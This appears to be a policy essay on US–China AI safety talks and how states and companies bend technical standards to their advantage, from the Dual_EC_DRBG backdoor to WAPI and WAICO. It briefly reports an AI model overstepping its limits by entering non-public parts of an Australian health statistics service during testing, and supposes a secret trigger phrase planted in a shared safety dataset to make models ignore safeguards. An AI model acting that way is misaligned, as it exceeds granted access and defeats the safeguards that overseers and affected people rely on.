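A second incident shows why the missing threshold matters. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during internal training and testing. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records on individuals. China was not affected, and nothing suggests a military danger, so under a narrow threshold the United States would not alert China. A broad threshold would require an alert, and many such alerts would show China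 where American models tend to misbehave. Drafters could limit this by requiring alerts only for incidents that threaten the other country.

EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for notifying each other and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. An incident-reporting standard that defines incidents and their severity levels would fill part of this gap.

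A channel can also fail because nobody uses it. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They also quote Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, who doubts the two sides would use the new channel effectively and points out that private companies have no part in it. Companies run the models, so a government can't warn its rival about an incident until a company reports it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful, because the channel depends on shared vulnerability and doesn't require the two sides to trust each other first.

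### Did the November dialogue take place?

The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects comes closer to capability knowledge than anything else on the official agenda. He raised it in a speech on 10 November, along with practices for keeping human judgement in command, according to a syndicated report on ChinaTechNews.com (2026). This is an American expectation, though, and China's public summary of the September agreement doesn't list these topics, according to EconoTimes.

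An exchange of this kind could be limited to the general testing procedure, but it would become risky if the participants compared prompts. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might begin with limited technical information that reveals no sensitive details, though he warns that distrust could hinder even that.

It is unclear whether officials held the session that both governments had promised for November. As of 17 November, they had announced no separate date for it. Bessent had said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen two days later would advance the dialogue, and Trump and Xi did discuss the subject there. Press accounts describe a conversation between the two presidents rather than a working session on testing methods.

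### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Some reports said they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) traces the phrase to Trump's interview with NBC. He said that both leaders were strongly interested in the subject and thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The phrase therefore rests on Trump's description of the conversation. It has no agreed definition, and nobody could check whether either country was complying.

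The other reported result is an agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans involved in military AI, which Bessent described to CNBC, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said in one version that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and in another that no major military operation should start without a human. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would break the first rule but not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

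The table sets out what each round of talks requires the two sides to disclose.

| Meeting | Publicly reported result | Information that either side must reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Exchange of views | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | None |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing signed on AI | None |
| Washington, September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | None specified, though using the channel means disclosing that an incident has happened |
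| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions | None |

Officials on both sides evidently found these commitments tolerable. The public record doesn't show whether they kept the commitments vague to protect technical secrets or because they disliked regulation. The record may also be incomplete, since officials can tell each other things in private that they never announce.

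### Trump's opposition to common rules

Trump has given plenty of reasons to think he dislikes regulation in itself. On 24 September, just before his talks with Xi, he dismissed new AI guardrails and said China agreed with him. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice), according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com reports that he also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

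According to BigGo Finance, Trump repeated in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulation to hold AI back, on the same day that he spoke of minimum guardrails. Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026), and his government is promoting its own international AI cooperation organisation. The September agreement is compatible with Trump's view because an incident channel doesn't stop any company from building or selling anything. A binding standard with a pass mark would be much harder to reconcile with that view, even if the text contained little technical knowledge.

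Lim and Kok report that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but opposes measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. Beijing would therefore resist a common limit on the computing power used in training, even if the limit revealed nothing about Chinese methods to the Americans.

### Tighter controls on chips

The US government has restricted hardware much more tightly than discussion. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. AsiaOne reports that the new restrictions cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese customers can rent computing power without importing anything. The most advanced American chip that China could still buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called the company's second tier, and Chinese companies had ordered few of them.

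Bessent saw no contradiction between the controls and the talks. He said that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Like the 2024 export rule, his position allows contact on subjects that officials regard as low-risk while keeping the most valuable technology under licence.

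The chip controls affect what American negotiators can safely put into a standard. They make efficient methods of training or prompting a model more valuable to Chinese companies, and neither the chip restrictions nor the exemption for standards work would clearly stop an American delegate from describing such a method. The controls don't make an incident alert or a promise to keep humans in command more valuable, because neither helps anyone use chips more efficiently.

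## How states and companies have used standards for their own advantage

A shared standard can favour one country even if nobody learns a secret from it. The country whose existing practice becomes the common rule has little to change, while others may have to redesign products, retrain staff or pay for patents. Governments and companies therefore compete to shape standards, and both the United States and China have done so.

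### Why a rule that helps everyone can still favour one side

An outcome is on the Pareto frontier when no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. Two countries can both gain by moving to the frontier and still disagree about which point on it to choose. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), Krasner argued that disputes over global communications were mainly about which point to choose, and that the relative power of states decided the outcome. Governments created common rules for telecommunications and the radio spectrum, where no country could settle matters alone, but not for radio broadcasting or observing other countries by satellite, where power was lopsided and states disagreed on basic principles.

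*Setting International Standards* (Mattli and Büthe, 2003) builds on a game called the Battle of the Sexes, in which each player ranks the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The table applies the game to a choice between an American and a Chinese draft.

| | China adopts the American draft | China adopts the Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|
| **US adopts the American draft** | US 4, China 3 | US 2, China 2 |
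| **US adopts the Chinese draft** | US 1, China 1 | US 3, China 4 |

Both countries prefer either common standard to separate standards, but each prefers its own draft, so the country that commits first has an advantage. If American industry has already committed to the American draft, China does best by adopting it too, because China prefers a common standard to separate ones.

This game fits telephones better than AI safety, because American and Chinese models can follow different safety rules and still work. Suppose each country therefore prefers keeping its own rule (3) to accepting its rival's (2). China would then keep its own rule even after the United States had committed to the American one, and the only stable outcome would be two separate standards. An AI safety standard that favors one side is thus more likely to fail than to bind an unwilling great power. Smaller countries have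 less choice, since they may have to follow the rules of whichever country supplies their AI.

### Who gets to move first

Krasner explains outcomes by power, but Büthe and Mattli put more weight on how well a country organises its experts. In *Standards for global markets* (2010), they report a 2001–02 survey with 1,385 responses from manufacturers in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Among European firms, 93% thought standards should be developed primarily at the international level, compared with 52% of American firms. American firms also found more often that the first draft of an international standard differed from their existing practice.

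The survey suggests that early involvement is the main reason for success. ISO and IEC committees settle a standard's scope first and its details later, and they don't reopen an earlier stage unless members reject the draft outright, so a firm that hears about a project late can change only the details. European countries usually have one national standards body, which passes news to firms and forms a single national position. The United States has hundreds of competing bodies that share what they know only with paying members. Büthe and Mattli conclude in *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) that influence in these organisations does not depend on a state's economic power.

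That conclusion goes further than the survey can support. The United States and Europe were about equally powerful, so comparing them can't show what happens when one side is much stronger. The survey also left out China, which, like the European countries, has a single national standards body and should do well if the theory is right.

In AI safety, American companies are probably the first movers for now, because Western developers were the first to publish safety frameworks. A common standard based on those frameworks would require less work from Anthropic or OpenAI than from a Chinese company that had never written a framework.

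### How trade law raises the stakes

Governments can use a standard to keep out foreign goods. In 1986 a Japanese product safety association adopted a standard for skis that no foreign manufacturer met. According to Büthe and Mattli, Japanese ski makers had asked for the standard, and the official reason was that Japanese snow was different.

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade is meant to prevent this. Members must base their product regulations on international standards where these exist, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety. A regulation that follows an international standard is also legally presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

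Whoever shapes an international standard can gain two advantages. One is market access. If India and Brazil base their regulations on a standard that matches a company's existing product, the company can sell there without changing the product, while its competitors have to adapt theirs. The other is a legal defense for domestic rules. A government can get its domestic standard adopted internationally, require every company in its market to follow it, and answer complaints by pointing out that the standard is international.

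Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023), in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, say that China has obtained cover in this way through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN telecoms agency. Participants often complain that the agency's standards arm, ITU-T, has weak procedures and lets geopolitics drive decisions. Bucknall and colleagues repeat the claim but call misuse by Chinese actors "more the exception than the rule". They cite Sheehan and Feldgoise for that judgement, so the two works count as one piece of evidence. That evidence describes how the manoeuvre works but not how often China has used it.

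The agreement covers goods, so it would apply more clearly to a robot or phone with built-in AI than to a model that customers use over the internet. Governments can also depart from an international standard for national security reasons, which the United States and China both readily invoke in AI.

### China's Wi-Fi security standard

In late 2003 China announced that from June 2004 all wireless network equipment sold there would have to use its own security standard, WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure). Most of the world used Wi-Fi, based on standards from the IEEE, a US-based engineers' association. China kept WAPI's encryption method secret, so foreign manufacturers needed Chinese partners to build it in. InternetNews' *Wi-Fi Leaders Want to Zap Beijing's WAPI* quotes an American industry group calling it unacceptable to force foreign companies to "co-produce with Chinese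 competitors". CIO's *China agrees to drop WAPI standard* reports that in April 2004, after meeting American trade officials, China suspended the requirement indefinitely and agreed to work with international standards bodies.

An international standard would have helped China defend its requirement legally. In October 2005 China submitted a revised WAPI to ISO for a fast-track vote alongside the IEEE's rival standard, 802.11i. InformationWeek reported that in the ballot, which closed in March 2006, 22% supported WAPI and 86% supported 802.11i. CERNET, China's education and research network, gives the result as 8 votes for WAPI and 24 for 802.11i. The two sets of figures are consistent if 36 members voted for or against WAPI and 28 voted for or against 802.11i.

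The Chinese group behind WAPI asked ISO to investigate, alleging that the IEEE had misled members and claiming to have 49 pieces of evidence, according to InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat*. ISO held a meeting in the Czech Republic in June 2006 to hear China's appeal, but the Chinese delegation walked out, according to Route Fifty's *More WiFi* (2006).

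China had more success in its own market. According to a document circulated at the WTO, its industry ministry told American officials in 2009 that it would approve phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI. The ministry also told them that no published rule required this. China then resubmitted WAPI to ISO, and in January 2010 a majority voted for it over American and British objections. The Linux Wireless wiki, which records these votes, reports little evidence of anyone using WAPI outside China.

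The unpublished approval policy therefore probably did more to put WAPI into phones than either ISO vote. A government with a large market can also impose its own AI rules on foreign companies, whether or not it joins a shared standard.

### Facial recognition at the ITU

In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom, were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. Developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy because they lack the resources to write their own. A company that shaped a standard could then benefit when governments bought equipment to specifications its products already met.

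Human rights advocates objected that the drafts went beyond technical requirements and recommended ways to use the technology. Engineers can reasonably specify how sharp a camera's image must be, but a standard that also describes how police might match faces in public places against a list makes a political choice look like a technical one.

The evidence that the attempt was made is stronger than the evidence that it worked. The ITU had approved some Chinese surveillance proposals by then, but ITU standards are voluntary, and a government can buy Chinese cameras because they are cheap, not because of a standard. Sheehan and Feldgoise note that many companies have stopped taking part in ITU-T or following its standards. That protects them from a bad standard but leaves fewer participants to oppose one. An AI safety standard could raise the same problem if, for example, it defined "harmful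 content" to include criticism of a government.

### A random-number standard with a suspected backdoor

The most serious known case of suspected sabotage in a standard concerns the United States. Encryption depends on random numbers that an outsider can't predict. Dual_EC_DRBG produces them from a secret number s and two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical curve whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. In simplified form, each round has two steps:

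1. The generator calculates sQ and outputs the point's x-coordinate, leaving out 16 bits.
2. It calculates sP, and that point's x-coordinate becomes the secret number for the next round.

Suppose that the person who chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person sees an output, tries the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values of the missing bits, and so recovers sQ. Multiplying by d gives

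d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

which reveals the next secret number and therefore every later output. Anyone who doesn't know d would find it practically impossible to calculate.

ISO adopted the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG as a standard in 2005, and NIST, the American standards institute, did so in 2006. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the two elliptic curve points it uses could have kept a secret number, d, that would let them predict its output, but the generator stayed in the standards. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had written the standard and become its sole editor. NIST then advised against using the generator and removed it from its recommendations in 2014. The NSA has never confirmed a backdoor and nobody has published d,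 but cryptographers widely believe that the agency has it.

A backdoor can also help an adversary. In 2015 the American company Juniper Networks found unauthorised code in its firewalls, which used Dual_EC_DRBG with a Q different from the standard's. Researchers discovered that an intruder had replaced Juniper's Q with another, which would let whoever chose it decrypt customers' traffic.

The affair damaged trust in later American proposals. The NSA had designed two ciphers for small devices, Simon and Speck, and proposed them to ISO. Reuters reported in 2017 that experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel suspected the agency of promoting ciphers it knew how to break. The NSA withdrew the weakest versions, but in 2018 ISO's encryption committee declined to include the ciphers in its standard for small devices. Another ISO committee accepted both for radio tags that year.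 Nobody has publicly shown a backdoor in either cipher, so the encryption committee may have rejected sound designs because the NSA had made them.

A shared AI test could contain a similar trap. If one country secretly knew a phrase that made any model trained on a common safety dataset ignore its safeguards, it could use the phrase against the other country's models, even if the two countries had shared no capability knowledge.

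### Do Chinese delegates dominate standards bodies?

China's presence in standards bodies has grown greatly. The most detailed count is in the United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), which draws on more than two decades of records. *China Standardization* (2026), a presentation from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, has newer figures from a former vice president of China's national standardisation institute.

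| Measure | China | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO leadership posts, 2023 | 373, up from 21 in 1998 | Third; OECD members together hold 84% | United States Studies Centre |
| ISO committee secretariats, early 2026 | 104 | Fourth | SESEC |
| Experts in ISO work, early 2026 | Over 14,000 | First | SESEC |
| IEC secretariats, 2024 | 15, up from 6 in 2012 | Germany 38, US 27 | United States Studies Centre |
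| Chinese companies' share of ITU-T telecoms contributions, 2021 | 55%, up from 4% in 2002 | More than all others combined | United States Studies Centre |

ISO's secretary-general, Sergio Mujica, said in China Daily (2025) that Chinese experts sat on about 99% of ISO's technical committees, while China led around 10% of them. The United States Studies Centre found that China held fewer leadership posts than its output of patents and scientific papers would suggest, while European countries held more.

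These numbers measure participation rather than influence. Each country has one vote when ISO adopts a standard, however many experts it sends. *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Strategy for Technical Standards* (2023), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that analysts focus on Chinese participation because it is easy to count, although it is a poor indicator of influence. The 55% share at the ITU is especially hard to interpret because China has paid companies subsidies for each proposal they submit to an international body. Sheehan and Feldgoise report that this led to many weak proposals that committees quickly reject.

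Evidence about conduct is scarcer. Sheehan and Feldgoise examined submissions from 15 American private-sector organisations to a government inquiry in 2021. One described an instance of undue Chinese influence, and two more said the concern existed. Sheehan and Feldgoise acknowledge that companies with business in China may have kept quiet. They also cite a *Wall Street Journal* report of two telecoms meetings at which Chinese participants were told to vote for Huawei's proposal. The manipulation is real, but nothing so far suggests that it is common or that it works well at ISO and the IEC, though the ITU is more vulnerable.

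Western governments also use standards to pursue their interests. American, European and Australian strategies say that standards should reflect national values. China accused the United States of hypocrisy when American export rules kept companies out of standards meetings. ITIF's *America's National Security Concerns Over China Shouldn't Imperil Its Leadership* (2023) calls the accusation fair, but says that China's own system is closed by design.

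### China's new AI organisation

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among the founding members and describes the organisation as outside the United Nations system. No major Western democracy joined. China's legislature has since ratified the agreement, and the foreign ministry now refers to 38 founding members, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026), a post on a personal page.

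Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) summarises the agreement's aim as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xi presented the organisation as a response to developing countries' call. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended, said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His principle supports wider membership, but it is also a reason to watch how much control the host country has.

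It is too early to call WAICO a rival standards body. Xinhua's summary of the treaty mentions cooperation and governance but no power to adopt standards. In his speech, Xi promised to improve "application standards", but he was describing China's own policy. He also offered 5,000 AI training places over five years, mainly for developing countries. Training may spread Chinese practice more effectively than a formal vote, because officials tend to write rules around the tests and tools they have learned to use.

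If WAICO did adopt standards, their status in trade law would depend partly on which countries could join. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a standard was not international because countries could join the organisation behind it only by invitation. China says it welcomes more members, and WAICO could have a stronger claim to write international standards if membership were actually open. If WAICO chose its members, China could not easily use the organisation's standards to defend Chinese rules under trade law.

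### Safety rules as a way to withhold technology

Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, raised the opposite worry at the UN Security Council in September 2026, when its representative said that governments must not turn safety measures into "instruments of denial of technology". In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) interprets this as criticism either of American chip controls or of rules that would favour a few top models over open ones.

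The warning is partly self-interested, since China wanted the chip controls loosened and Pakistan belongs to China's new organisation, but the risk is real. A standard might accept test results only from approved laboratories, all of them in rich countries, or require security hardware that the United States refuses to export. A developer in Pakistan would then fail the standard no matter how safe its model was.

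The best reply is to keep testing standards separate from chip controls, which are national export rules. A country can agree to a testing standard without endorsing those controls. Drafters can also check whether developers in every member country can obtain everything the standard requires. If not, they can allow equivalent equipment or accept results from a regional laboratory.

### Do heavy testing rules favour rich companies?

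Companies have also been accused of using standards for their own advantage. At the same Security Council meeting, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked governments for shared rules. Roytburg observes that a few well-funded companies can most easily afford extensive testing and verification. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the council that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI. He said that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company, the safeguards on closed American models blocked his team from using those models for defence, so it used an open Chinese model.

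Suppose a standard requires tests that cost $20 million a year. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.04% of it on the tests, while a company with $50 million would spend 40%. The large company might welcome the standard even if the tests achieved nothing, because it would have one less competitor.

A rule that benefits a company may still be necessary. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous if its developer is small. Drafters can limit the burden on small developers by requiring expensive tests only for models that cheaper screening shows to be highly capable, and governments can pay for a public institute to do the testing. Some leading open-weight developers, such as Alibaba, are large companies. Some of the proposals would also cost little. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested starting with agreements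 every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

Open models raise a harder problem because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a company that sells access to a closed model can fix a fault or withdraw the model later. A standard that relies on monitoring and correction after release would therefore exclude open models. One that relies on tests before release would treat both kinds alike, though an open model would need a larger margin of safety because users can remove its safeguards.

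### Which remedies would work?

Open drafting has the best record in encryption. NIST ran a public competition from 1997 to 2000 to replace an ageing American cipher, and cryptographers around the world attacked the 15 candidates. The winner, by two Belgians, became the Advanced Encryption Standard, which banks and governments now use worldwide. China also had more success once it published a cipher. WAPI's cipher was secret when China first tried to impose it, but China published it in 2006, and ISO adopted it as one of its standard ciphers in 2021.

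Openness helps outsiders find problems, but someone still has to act on them. Experts warned about Dual_EC_DRBG seven years before NIST removed it. A standards body could commit to answering every serious technical objection publicly by a fixed date, and to suspending the disputed clause until it does. The United States Studies Centre recommends publishing votes and proposals, which would let researchers measure influence instead of counting delegates.

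Under AI safety standards, test questions about weapons have to stay secret, so outsiders can't check them for bias. Two rivals could agree on a large pool of questions and choose the test from it at random. Each side would pick a secret number and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, so that it couldn't change the number later. Both would then reveal their numbers, and the sum would determine which questions were used. Neither could steer the result as long as the other chose its number honestly. The pool itself could still be biased, so each side would also need to contribute questions and have the right to challenge the other's.

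Consensus rules make it difficult for one country to force a text through. An ISO draft needs support from two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote, and it fails if more than a quarter of all votes are negative. In a ballot of 36 members, ten opponents can stop it. Members must also give technical reasons for their objections, which makes purely political obstruction harder. The same rules let a minority block a useful standard, and they make the process slow. According to Sheehan and Feldgoise, it usually takes eighteen months to three years or more, and AI developers release several generations of models in that time.

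The strongest protection against capture in ordinary standard-setting is that compliance is voluntary. Companies ignored weak ITU standards, and when ISO's members could not agree on one shipping container, ISO published several designs and let the market choose. This protection is much weaker for AI safety, because customers may choose the cheapest standard rather than the safest, and a government serious about safety will want to make the standard compulsory. Capture would then do more damage, so a safety standard should pass a stricter review before it becomes law.

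Reviewers need enough expertise to disagree with the most powerful participant. After the Dual_EC_DRBG affair, an outside committee told NIST that it could take the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess and reject it. In AI, the leading companies employ many of the best specialists, and a reviewer who hopes to work for one may hesitate to criticise it. A publicly funded panel from several countries, whose members declare their interests, would reduce this problem. It should include experts from countries without a leading AI company, though they may need training and access to models to contribute on equal terms.

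Outcome-based wording removes another source of advantage. If a standard prescribes a particular way to make a model refuse dangerous requests, the company that invented the method gains a head start and perhaps patent royalties. A standard that sets only the required result lets a Chinese developer use a different method. Bucknall and colleagues recommend that governments wanting to coordinate phrase protocols in terms of outcomes, and the WTO agreement favors rules about a product's performance over rules about its design.

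A standard that requires a certain result can still be unfair if one side chooses how to measure it. Suppose a model must refuse 95% of dangerous requests and all the test requests are in English. An American model might pass easily but fail the same test in Chinese, while a Chinese model might do the reverse. Testing in both languages, with the same pass mark in each, would remove that advantage and make the test better at finding dangerous models.
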